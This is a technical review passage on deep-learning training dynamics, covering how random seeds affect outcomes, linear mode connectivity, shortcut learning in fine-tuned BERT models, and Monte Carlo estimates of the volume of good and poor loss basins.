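Weight decay during pretraining may produce a better starting point for fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that language models pretrained with stronger weight decay improved more during fine-tuning. Some of them ended up outperforming models that had been better before fine-tuning.

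## How much ordinary random starts differ

Plain SGD can reach poor minima from very large starting weights or from weights that have first fitted random labels. Most networks start from moderate random weights, drawn afresh for each run by a standard recipe. Runs also differ in the order of the training examples, and often in the random crops and flips applied to images. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Changing the seed usually changes both the starting weights and the order of the examples, so comparing seeds cannot separate their effects unless the experiment holds one fixed.

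### Barriers between solutions

Researchers often compare two trained networks by mixing their weights. If the networks have weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the points $\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, form the straight line between them. The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss on that line, compared with a straight-line average of the losses at its ends:

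$$B(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2\big)-\alpha L(\theta_1)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\Big].$$

Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is about zero. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measure the barrier in classification error instead of loss and count anything below two percentage points as zero.

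A set of solutions can be called a linear basin if the straight line between any two of them crosses no loss barrier. A low-loss basin is a broader idea because it can be curved. Frankle and colleagues cite earlier work by Draxler, Garipov and others, who joined networks from different random starts by curved paths along which the loss stayed nearly constant. Two networks can therefore share a low-loss basin even when the straight line between them crosses a high barrier.

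Two networks can have zero barrier between them and still have learned different functions. In the earlier linear regression with two weights, every point between the solutions $(1,1)$ and $(6,-4)$ also fits the training example, so the barrier is zero, but the two solutions give different predictions on new inputs.

To find out when training settles on a linear basin, Frankle and colleagues trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training them with different data orders and different random image alterations. Because the copies began with the same weights, any barrier between the final networks came from the later randomness. The table shows how early they could copy the network and still end with no barrier in test error.

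| Network | Dataset | Earliest copying point with no barrier |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | Start of training |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% of training (step 1,000) |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% of training (step 2,000) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% of training (epoch 28) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% of training (epoch 18) |

When Frankle and colleagues copied the four larger networks at the start of training, the error on the line between the trained copies rose to the level of random guessing. This rise, or barrier, shrank when the copies were made later, perhaps because later copies had fewer steps to drift apart. Frankle and colleagues tested this explanation on the two CIFAR-10 networks by giving every copy a full-length training run, and the barriers hardly changed. On ImageNet, the copies had to be made later to remove the barrier in training error than to remove the one in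 test error, and for Inception-v3 the barrier in training error did not disappear within the range they tested.

In these larger networks, the weights a little later in training determine the linear basin, while the initial weights alone do not. Networks in different basins had similar accuracy. ResNet-20 reached 91.7% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points across three random starts. It is still unclear why trained networks are linearly connected, and Yunis argues that the common theoretical explanations do not fit the evidence.

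### Very small changes to the start

The opposite experiment keeps the data order fixed and changes only the weights. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, copied it at a chosen step, and added a small disturbance to one copy. Both copies then saw the same minibatches and image alterations for the rest of training.

Disturbing the weights at the start of training by 0.01% of their size, or changing a single weight, was enough to produce a large barrier between the final networks. The same disturbances had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only disturbances of about 10% of the weights' initial size produced a barrier.

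The direction of the disturbance mattered little at the start of training. Kwok and colleagues found high barriers with both random directions and the direction of one extra training step. Making the network wider and shallower reduced its sensitivity, as did a longer warm-up, when the learning rate gradually rises from a low value. Combining the two reduced the sensitivity further but did not remove it. The name "butterfly effect" is a loose comparison to chaotic systems such as the weather, because small differences grow exponentially in those systems and the distance between the two copies did not.

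Training is so sensitive to the starting weights that even rounding errors can matter in practice. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, reports Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing one bit in the starting weights makes two runs' predictions differ as much as any other source of randomness does. Jordan repeated the experiment and confirmed the result, but found that it depends on the length of training.

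Near an ordinary random start, the sets of weights that lead to different linear basins must lie very close together, but this does not show that a small change to the start can turn a good solution into a poor one. The ResNet18 networks that Liu and colleagues first trained on random labels all ended with low test accuracy under plain SGD, whatever the seed. Small changes to the start may have altered which poor solution each run reached without leading to a better one.

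Pretrained networks are usually far less sensitive than random ones, although more pretraining does not always help. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned saved versions of BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, on several classification tasks. On two, the version with the most pretraining had the highest barriers. They also found that longer pretraining could reduce stability in OLMo, the family of models that Springer and colleagues had found harder to fine-tune after very long pretraining.

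### Reordering hidden units

Some barriers separate networks that compute exactly the same function. Consider a network with two hidden ReLU units and no bias terms:

$$f(x)=a_1\max(0,b_1x)+a_2\max(0,b_2x).$$

With incoming weights $b=(1,-1)$ and outgoing weights $a=(1,-1)$, one unit handles positive inputs, the other handles negative inputs, and the output is always $x$. Swapping the units gives $b=(-1,1)$ and $a=(-1,1)$, which leaves the output unchanged. The different order alone creates a barrier between the two settings, because all four weights are zero halfway between them and the network there outputs zero for every input.

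This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer with 10 hidden units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and each gives the same function, so every solution has many exact copies elsewhere in weight space. To allow for this, researchers reorder the units of one network to match those of the other before they measure the barrier. In weight matching, a common method, they look for the order that brings the two sets of weights closest together.

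Kwok and colleagues summarise work by Entezari and colleagues and by Ainsworth and colleagues showing that networks trained from independent random starts can become linearly connected after their units are reordered. Some of the apparent variety among minima is therefore only a difference in the order of the units.

In the butterfly experiment, Kwok and colleagues used weight matching to reorder networks whose starts had differed by a tiny disturbance, but the barriers did not fall. They conclude that the networks had probably learned different functions. Their measurements support this, because activity in the last hidden layer tended to differ more between two networks when the barrier was higher. The evidence is not conclusive, since weight matching minimises the distance between the weights, not the barrier, and may have missed an order that would have lowered it.

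Even perfect reordering would not fully show how much networks from different random starts differ, because linearly connected networks can still classify individual images differently. Comparing the networks' predictions is more direct.

### Differences in test accuracy

Jordan trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times for each of four training lengths, changing only the seed.

| Epochs of training | Standard deviation of test accuracy | Gap between best and worst run |
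|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 points | 13.2 points |
| 4 | 0.56 points | 6.6 points |
| 16 | 0.19 points | 1.7 points |
| 64 | 0.15 points | 1.4 points |

After 64 epochs, the mean accuracy was 94.42% and the best runs exceeded 95%. Jordan argues that the best runs were mostly lucky with the particular 10,000 images in the test set. When Jordan split the test set in half to check this, the quarter of runs that scored highest on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

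The same conclusion follows from looking at individual images. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the runs and another by 60.7%. If the two outcomes were unrelated, 21.97% of the runs would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Suppose that all errors are independent in this way and that a share $\varepsilon_i$ of runs misclassify image $i$. The variance of the test error over $n$ images is then

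$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

For the 64-epoch runs, this formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. Real differences in quality between the networks would increase the measured value, because a better network would make fewer mistakes on all kinds of images at once. From the small excess, Jordan estimates that accuracy on unlimited new data has a standard deviation of 0.033 points, or about three images in 10,000. After 4 epochs the estimate is 0.52 points, so nearly all of the spread at that stage reflects real differences.

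Jordan also explains why some spread on a finite test set is unavoidable. The explanation relies on a calibration property that earlier researchers had observed in groups of trained networks. If 30% of the networks call an image a cat, then about 30% of such images really are cats. With two classes, suppose a share $q$ of the networks assign an image to class A. The image belongs to class A with probability $q$, so a randomly chosen network is wrong with probability

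$$q(1-q)+(1-q)q=2q(1-q).$$

The variance of its error on that image is $q(1-q)$, exactly half as much. If the networks barely differ in true accuracy, the variance of their error rates on a test set of $n$ images is therefore about the average error rate divided by $2n$. With an average error rate of 5% and 10,000 images, the standard deviation is 0.16 percentage points. The formula closely matched the measured values across 511 two-class tasks that Jordan made by grouping the CIFAR-10 classes.

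Jordan also cites earlier findings that two independently trained networks disagree on about as many test images as each gets wrong. At 94.42% accuracy, that is roughly 560 of 10,000. The seed noticeably affects which images a network gets wrong but hardly changes the number of errors.

*94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) compared several much faster training methods, with 10,000 runs of each. For every method, the estimated variance on unlimited new data was at most a fifth of the variance on the test set.

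These runs also put an upper limit on how often ordinary training ends at a poor minimum. All 60,000 of Jordan's 64-epoch networks scored above 93%. If one run in 20,000 ended at a poor minimum, the chance of seeing none in 60,000 runs would be only about 5%. Wu and colleagues based their similar claim on only twenty-four runs.

However, Jordan trained with momentum, weight decay and data augmentation. Liu and colleagues found that with all three, even a random-label start did no measurable harm to ResNet18, so Jordan's result is weak evidence about plain SGD. Removing augmentation from Jordan's setup lowered mean accuracy to 87.5%, and the variance between runs was 3.5 times that of networks that reached the same mean accuracy with augmentation but only a fifth of the data. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), a study of ResNets on CIFAR-10, similarly argues that the effect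 of initialisation depends on whether the training method preserves information about the start.

Jordan found that accuracy varies much more between seeds when fine-tuning is unstable or when the test data differ from the training data. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases, and estimated the standard deviation of true accuracy at 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. For ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the estimate was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object.

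### Networks that differ only on unfamiliar data

The most striking differences between seeds appear on test data that the training set represents poorly. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of one pretrained BERT model on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies differed in data order and in the random starting weights of the final classification layer. That layer has about 2,300 weights, and the roughly 110 million others started the same in every run.

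On new MNLI examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any sentence made from its words. The table shows accuracy on pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer, where guessing would score 50%.

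| Type of pair | Example (the first sentence does not imply the second) | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. / The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. / The author saw the judge. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
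| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. / The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. / The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Accuracy on sentences with swapped subjects and objects ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. Independent errors largely average out over many sentences, so they cannot explain such a wide range, and the models must have learned different rules. However, all 100 models failed on passives, and accuracy was fairly consistent in the other main categories of HANS.

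McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that are equally attractive during training, so which one a model reaches depends almost arbitrarily on its initial weights and the data order. Both changed in every run, so the experiment does not show which matters more. The models also trained for only three epochs, so they may not have fitted every training example, as an interpolating solution would.

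Whether a minimum counts as poor can depend on which new data is used to test it. All 100 solutions do about equally well on new MNLI examples, but some do much worse than others on sentences with swapped subjects and objects.

### Basins and shortcuts

The McCoy models also provide evidence that a network's linear basin can be related to the rule it learns. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, measured the loss on new MNLI examples along straight lines between the weights of pairs of these models. Models that did well on the sentence pairs with overlapping words were linearly connected to each other, as were models that did badly on them. There was usually a loss barrier between models from different groups.

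Juneja and colleagues sorted all the models into groups using a stricter measure, the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any segment of the line between two models. If the loss at five evenly spaced points from one model to the other is 1.0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 and 1.0, the ordinary barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds its value at the ends. The convexity gap is 0.4 because the loss rises from 0.4 to 0.8 in the middle.

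Grouping the models by convexity gap produced two clusters. Models in the larger cluster tended to use sentence structure, although they often relied on a different shortcut based on that structure. Models in the smaller cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. Cluster membership predicted accuracy on the overlapping-word pairs much better than the sharpness of the minimum did. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes dividing the models by this accuracy as essentially equivalent to dividing them by basin. Juneja and colleagues describe a more gradual relation, in which models near the edge of the structural cluster behave a little more like those in the other one. The clusters also differ somewhat in accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples.

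Juneja and colleagues found similar clusters for two other tasks, one of which was recognising duplicate questions. As fine-tuning on this task continued, models near the boundary between the clusters sometimes moved to the one that generalised better, but those near the centre of either cluster moved further into it. More training of the same kind would therefore not have corrected every model that used the shortcut.

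This result differs from that of Frankle and colleagues, whose image networks had nearly the same accuracy despite lying in separate linear basins. Finding out whether two solutions generalise differently requires a test on which their rules give different answers, because a barrier between them does not show this.

### Seeds in language-model pretraining

In the BERT experiments, only a small part of the network started from random weights. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) varied the seed for all of pretraining. They added nine runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, for a total of ten runs per size. The models had 14 million to 410 million weights. Each new seed changed both the starting weights and the composition of the training batches.

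Most runs of the same size had similar accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests. To compare individual answers, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed rate of agreement $p_o$ for the rate expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Kappa between runs was about 0.5 at the end of training. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. As with the image networks, runs with similar accuracy can differ on many individual answers. Kappa was highest, at about 0.7, after only 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when the models had just begun to give non-random answers.

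Two of the ten runs with 410 million weights had clearly unusual accuracy, and they were the only runs whose loss jumped suddenly during training. Such rare failures differ from poor minima, because a run that trains poorly fits its data less well than the others.

Runs that look alike after pretraining may still differ in what they can learn next. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained a small Transformer 278 times on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, so the model had to infer its position from the statements. They then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines connecting cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world, while the test examples mixed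 cities from the two groups.

The final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 of the 278 models scored 0.30 or more. Most models, including many that failed the mixed test, did well on new examples of the kind used for fine-tuning, with a median accuracy of 0.89. Pretraining loss was a weak predictor of accuracy on the mixed test, since only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the best 15.

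Yang and Park attribute the difference to how each model represents the cities internally. When they supplied the true coordinates to the hidden layers throughout training, mean accuracy on the mixed test rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Supplying shuffled coordinates had no effect. They also trained two weak models to imitate the internal representation of a strong one, and accuracy rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Imitating only the strong model's outputs left accuracy at about 0.07. The strong model's internal representation therefore accounts for part of its advantage.

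The task is artificial, and a range this wide may be unusual. Yang and Park also fine-tuned the ten seeds of two Pythia models on questions that combine two separately learned facts, such as which country a person's city is in. Accuracy across seeds ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for the model with 160 million weights and from 0.30 to 0.54 for the one with 410 million.

### Starting weights or data order

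Few of these experiments separate the effect of the starting weights from that of data order, and the ones that do have reached different conclusions. According to Jordan's summary of earlier work on images, Fort and colleagues and Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that the starting weights had more influence on the predictions, while Bouthillier and colleagues found that data order mattered more. The butterfly effect may explain part of the disagreement. If almost any small change early in training is enough to produce most of the variation, the two effects cannot simply add up, and the share attributed to each may depend on details such as the learning rate.

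*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares the effects of starting weights and data order on a language model with 300 million weights, using five runs for each condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, their variances would add, and the last figure would be about 0.0105. The measured value is lower, which is consistent with either change alone causing most of the variation. But a standard deviation from five runs is uncertain by about a third, so this is weak evidence.

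*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) also found that both sources affected accuracy on unfamiliar examples to a similar extent. Neither affected accuracy on examples like those in the training set.

PolyPythias includes versions of the 160-million-weight model intended to vary only the starting weights or only the data order. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used them to study how different kinds of text contribute at each stage of training, and reports that the pattern may depend somewhat more on data order than on starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) casts doubt on any such comparison, because its checks of the saved weights indicate that the models released as having different starting weights actually share both the starting weights and the data order of the original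 Pythia-160M. These models nevertheless ended training about as far from the original in weight space as the models with a different data order. This resembles the butterfly effect in image networks, though a large distance between weights does not by itself mean that the models behave differently.

Yang and Park took the starting weights and data orders from ten of their fine-tuning runs and paired them in new combinations. A run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights would work with other data orders, or how well its data order would work with other starting weights. Good fine-tuning here depended on the particular combination of the two.

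## Measuring the volume of good and poor basins

None of the 60,000 networks in Jordan's longest experiment reached a poor minimum. A possible explanation is the volume hypothesis, which holds that poor minima take up so little of weight space that random starts hardly ever lead to one. To test this, researchers have deliberately produced poor minima and compared the regions around them with those around ordinary solutions.

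Wu and colleagues argued that good minima have wider basins of attraction than poor ones, and that in a high-dimensional space a small difference in width becomes an enormous difference in volume. Two years later, Huang and colleagues made a similar argument about low-loss basins.

### Making poor minima

Wu and colleagues trained networks to minimise

$$L_{\text{train}}(\theta)+\gamma\,L_{\text{attack}}(\theta),$$

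where the second term is the loss on the wrongly labelled attack set. By varying $\gamma$ and the size of the attack set, they obtained solutions with a wide range of test accuracies.

The real training sets were kept small to leave enough images for the attack sets. A convolutional network with 3,781 weights learned the first 512 training images of MNIST or SVHN, and a ResNet-32 with about half a million weights learned the first 10,000 of CIFAR-10. The remaining training images, with wrong labels, formed the attack sets.

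Wu and colleagues estimated the size of each basin from the curvature of the loss. Moving a distance $u$ from a minimum along a direction with curvature $h$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12hu^2$. This rise reaches a threshold $\epsilon$ at $u=\sqrt{2\epsilon/h}$, so the volume of the low-loss basin is proportional to the product of $1/\sqrt h$ over all directions. For the small network, they added up the logarithms of the largest curvatures, which gives a higher total for a narrower basin. This took too much computation for the ResNet-32, so they instead estimated the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, the square root of the sum of the squared curvatures.

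Solutions with low test accuracy had much higher curvature in both networks. The sum of logarithms could not separate solutions of similar accuracy, and Wu and colleagues call curvature only a rough guide to volume. The Frobenius norm can even rank the volumes of two basins in the wrong order. For example, a basin with curvatures of 10 and 0.1 along its two directions has a higher norm than one with a curvature of 3 along both, about 10 against 4.2, but covers three times the area.

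Wu and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument for two-layer networks. For ReLU units and a large training set, they derived the bound

$$2\,\mathbb E\lVert\nabla_xf\rVert^2\le\lVert H_c\rVert_F^2+\lVert B\rVert_F^4 .$$

The left side measures how rapidly the output changes with the input, $H_c$ is the Hessian with respect to the hidden units' bias terms, and $B$ holds their incoming weights. So if the weights are small, a function that varies rapidly must have a sharp minimum. But the bound also allows a smooth function to have a sharp minimum, so it does not show that good solutions are always flat.

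Huang and colleagues used a different loss for the extra examples, which they call poison:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1-\beta}{|D_t|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_t}-\log p_\theta(x,y)+\frac{\beta}{|D_p|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}-\log\big[1-p_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

Here $D_t$ is the training set, $D_p$ is the poison set, and $p_\theta(x,y)$ is the probability that the network assigns to label $y$. The labels in the poison set are correct, but the second term is small only when the network gives them low probability, regardless of which wrong labels it prefers. SVHN suited this method because it comes with 531,000 extra images. By raising $\beta$, Huang and colleagues could lower test accuracy gradually while training accuracy stayed above 99.5%.

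Both groups concluded that generalisation depends mainly on the shape of the loss and much less on the optimiser. Wu and colleagues trained three networks on 10,000 MNIST images, using either full-batch gradient descent or minibatches of 128. Minibatches improved test accuracy by 1.5 points at most, and every network scored above 96%. Huang and colleagues trained a VGG13 network on CIFAR-10 with thirteen methods, two of which do not follow the gradient. All thirteen gave far better test accuracy than a linear model with about 298,000 weights, which also fitted the training data but scored 49% on the test set.

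These comparisons show that good generalisation does not require minibatch noise, but they do not rule out an implicit bias common to all methods that start from random weights and improve them in small steps.

### From radius to volume

Huang and colleagues estimated the volumes of low-loss basins by a Monte Carlo method, which replaces an exact calculation with an average over random samples. Starting at the trained weights, they moved in a random direction $u$ and recorded the distance $r(u)$ at which the loss reached 0.1. They repeated this for 3,000 directions. In a plane, the area of such a region is $\pi$ times the average of $r^2$. With $n$ weights, the volume is

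$$V=\omega_n\,\mathbb E_u\big[r(u)^n\big],\qquad \omega_n=\frac{\pi^{n/2}}{\Gamma(1+n/2)},$$

where $\omega_n$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 and $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions.

The power $n$ turns small differences in radius into huge differences in volume. If one basin has a radius 10% larger than another in every direction and the network has a million weights, the ratio of their volumes is

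$$1.1^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx10^{41{,}393},$$

or about 41,000 orders of magnitude.

For SVHN, Huang and colleagues found that the basins around good minima were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume than those around poor ones. They reported that their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 had 269,722 weights. If the SVHN network was the same size, a radius about 9% larger would account for 10,000 orders of magnitude in volume.

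They attributed the larger radius to the wide margins of good solutions. A small change to the weights moves the decision boundary. If the boundary is far from every training point, it can move some way before it misclassifies any of them, so the loss stays low. They illustrated this with a swiss roll, a two-dimensional problem in which the points of two classes lie along intertwined spirals. The poor solution's boundary ran so close to the training points that many of them sat on small islands surrounded by the other class.

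### Faults of the estimate

The Monte Carlo method measures only the part of the basin that straight lines from the trained weights can reach without leaving it. Suppose a network computes $w_2w_1x$ and its loss is low whenever $w_1w_2$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2. This region is a curved strip that narrows as it extends but has infinite area. Fan and colleagues derived a formula for the area that straight lines from $(1,1)$ can reach within such a strip, and here it gives only 0.68.

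A more serious fault is that the average of $r^n$ depends almost entirely on the largest radius in the sample. With a million weights, a direction whose radius is 1% longer than another's contributes about $10^{4{,}321}$ times as much. Scherlis and Belrose found that even for a network with 4,810 weights, the estimate was very close to the value from the single largest sample.

Long directions can be important but very rare, so a random sample nearly always misses them. Suppose a basin is an ellipsoid in a million dimensions, with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the other half. A random direction is a mixture of all the axes, and its radius $r$ satisfies

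$$\frac1{r^2}\approx\frac12\left(\frac1{1^2}+\frac1{10^2}\right)=0.505,$$

which gives $r\approx1.41$. The true volume of the ellipsoid equals that of a ball with radius $\sqrt{1\times10}\approx3.16$. The estimate is therefore about 350,000 orders of magnitude too small.

The error can change which of two basins appears larger. A ball of radius 2 has the same radius in every direction, so its estimated volume is correct and greater than the estimate for the ellipsoid. Yet the ellipsoid is about 199,000 orders of magnitude larger than the ball. Sampling a few hundred more directions would not reveal the mistake, because the ellipsoid's radius would again be near 1.41 in nearly all of them.

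Scherlis and Belrose point out that the errors are almost entirely underestimates. The average of the estimates over all possible samples equals the true volume, so the probability that an estimate is too large by $m$ orders of magnitude is at most $10^{-m}$. Each estimate is therefore a very safe lower bound, but comparing the lower bounds of two basins does not establish which basin is larger.

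The method also depends on the scale of the weights in each layer. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the function. Take the network $a\max(0,bx)$ with the loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive. At any minimum, the curvature in the steepest direction is $a^2+b^2$. This is 2 for $a=b=1$ and 100.01 for $a=10$ and $b=0.1$, although both settings give the same output for every input.

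Dinh and colleagues also proved that, in a two-layer ReLU network, the whole low-loss basin around any minimum where neither layer is zero has infinite volume. Around any such minimum there is a small box in which the loss stays low. Rescaling the layers moves this box without changing the loss at any of its points. If the two layers have the same number of weights, the boxes all have the same volume, and infinitely many of them fit without overlapping. Otherwise, rescaling can make the volume of a single box arbitrarily large.

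The part of the basin that straight lines can reach has a finite area in the two-weight strip above, and Fan and colleagues noticed that rescaling leaves this area unchanged. Rescaling does change the volume when the layers have different numbers of weights. If the first layer has $n_1$ weights and the second has $n_2$, multiplying the first layer's weights by $\alpha$ and dividing the second's by $\alpha$ multiplies the reachable volume by $\alpha^{n_1-n_2}$. A network for MNIST with 256 hidden units and no bias terms has 200,704 weights in the first layer and 2,560 in the second. Doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's increases the volume by almost 60,000 orders of magnitude, six times the minimum gap that Huang and colleagues reported for SVHN.

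Wu and colleagues answered Dinh and colleagues by noting that training usually starts near zero and keeps the weights small, so it rarely reaches the extreme rescalings in the proof. Fan and colleagues multiply each random step by the size of the weights in the same layer or convolutional filter. If a layer's weights double, the steps double too, which cancels the effect of the rescaling. Huang and colleagues used a similar normalisation for their plots of the loss, but left open how to define volume correctly when rescaling does not change the function.

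### Weighting by the starting distribution

If $\rho$ is the probability density of the starting weights, the local volume that Scherlis and Belrose use for a region $A$ is the probability of starting there:

$$\mu_0(A)=\int_A\rho(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

A region's local volume can never exceed 1. Even an unbounded region has a small local volume if most of it lies among very large weights, which the starting distribution almost never produces.

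They also define the region differently. A low-loss region contains all kinds of networks that fit the data, while theirs contains only networks that behave almost like the trained one. They compare the output probabilities $p$ of the trained network with the probabilities $q$ of a changed one using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

which is zero when the two are identical. The threshold for the region is an average divergence of 0.01.

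Scherlis and Belrose reduce the underestimate by sampling more often the directions in which the network is less sensitive to changes in its weights, and correcting the average for this uneven sampling. They estimate the sensitivity from the running average of each weight's squared gradient, which the Adam optimiser already stores. The new estimates were clearly larger. Because overestimates are extremely unlikely, the larger values are also more accurate, though nobody knows how close they are to the true volumes.

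For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate the probability of drawing an equivalent network at random as

$$\frac{1}{10^{360{,}000{,}000}} .$$

This is about 12 orders of magnitude for each weight. The narrowness of the region may explain only part of this, because the local volume also falls when training enlarges the weights. Under a normal distribution centred at zero, a narrow interval five standard deviations from zero is about 270,000 times less probable than one of the same width at zero. A poor solution with large weights could therefore have a smaller local volume than a good one even if the regions around them had the same shape.

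Scherlis and Belrose tested whether local volume is linked to generalisation by training a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with 3.4 million weights, on CIFAR-10 with the poisoning method of Huang and colleagues. The poisoned network ended with a smaller local volume than the normal one. Its volume was also smaller when they measured behaviour only on clean training images, where the two networks performed equally well. Measuring local volume can therefore reveal a poor solution without test images.

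During much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger local volume. Its volume fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, around the time its loss on new images began to rise sharply. Scherlis and Belrose explain that local volume shrinks as a network learns, and that the poison slowed learning at first. Before about 30,000 steps, the network with the larger local volume performed worse, so local volume indicates how well a network generalises only when both networks already fit the training data.

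They also set out how volume relates to the outcome of training. Let $P(A)$ be the probability that training ends in a region $A$ with low loss, and let $d_A=P(A)/\mu_0(A)$ be the factor by which training raises the probability of being there. For two such regions,

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\log\frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)}+\log\frac{d_A}{d_B}.$$

In the one-weight landscape described earlier, the last term outweighs the tenfold difference in volume. Gradient descent raises the probability of the broad basin from 0.2 to 0.3, a factor of 1.5, and that of the sharp basin from 0.02 to 0.7, a factor of 35.

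Scherlis and Belrose think the volume term is probably the larger of the two in real networks, but they measured only volumes. They suggest measuring the set of starting weights that lead to a given final behaviour, which would come close to a direct test. They doubt a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which the probability of reaching any weights depends only on their loss and the starting distribution. That version fails even within a single basin, because gradient descent moves down steep directions much faster than shallow ones.

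### Basins learned from more data

A poisoned network is trained on more examples than a normal one, and some of those examples have wrong labels. Fitting more examples could shrink the basin even if all the labels were correct. Fan and colleagues investigated this in November 2025 by comparing solutions learned from larger and smaller sets of correctly labelled data.

They first repeated the poisoning test with fully connected networks on 6,000 MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a loss threshold of 0.1 and 500 random directions. Adding wrongly labelled images equal to about 3% of the training set was enough to shrink the basins noticeably, except that on CIFAR-10 a little poison did not shrink the basin for some random seeds.

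Fan and colleagues then trained networks on correctly labelled sets of different sizes and measured all the basins using the loss on a small set. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so its weights are an interpolating solution for those 60. Its basin was much smaller than that of a network trained on the 60 images alone, but its test accuracy was 97.7%, compared with 67.5% for the other network. Fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern, with 52.8% accuracy after training on the full set and 19.7% after training on 50 images.

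On the loss landscape of 60 MNIST images, the network trained on only those images also had a larger average radius and a larger minimum radius, so the result does not depend on a few unusually long directions. The pattern persisted with 50 directions instead of 500, with a lower loss threshold, with plain SGD and with convolutional networks. These checks make random error an unlikely cause, but a systematic difference in basin shape could still distort the comparison, as it does for the ellipsoid and the ball.

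On MNIST and CIFAR-10, solutions found by training on a given set had larger basins than solutions learned from more data. This fits the volume explanation's claim that training favours large basins. But the solutions in the larger basins generalised worse, so a preference for volume cannot by itself explain good generalisation from little data.

Fan and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to a change in which basins are largest. A new example raises the loss of most solutions that fitted the earlier examples. The basin that was largest on the small dataset may then shrink or disappear, leaving one that was relatively small as the largest. In their MNIST network, the largest radius in the sample fell roughly in proportion to $D^{-0.18}$, where $D$ is the number of training images. Going from 60 to 60,000 images therefore shrinks the radius by a factor of about 3.6. Because the network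 has about 235,000 weights, the estimated volume falls by about 129,000 orders of magnitude. With a loss threshold of 0.01, the exponent is $-0.26$, so the rate depends partly on how one defines the basin.

Fan and colleagues report that a small amount of poisoned data, which has wrong labels, shrinks a basin more than the same amount of correctly labelled data. They suggest that most sharp minima generalise poorly and only a few generalise very well, which would make it hard to improve a network simply by searching for sharper solutions.

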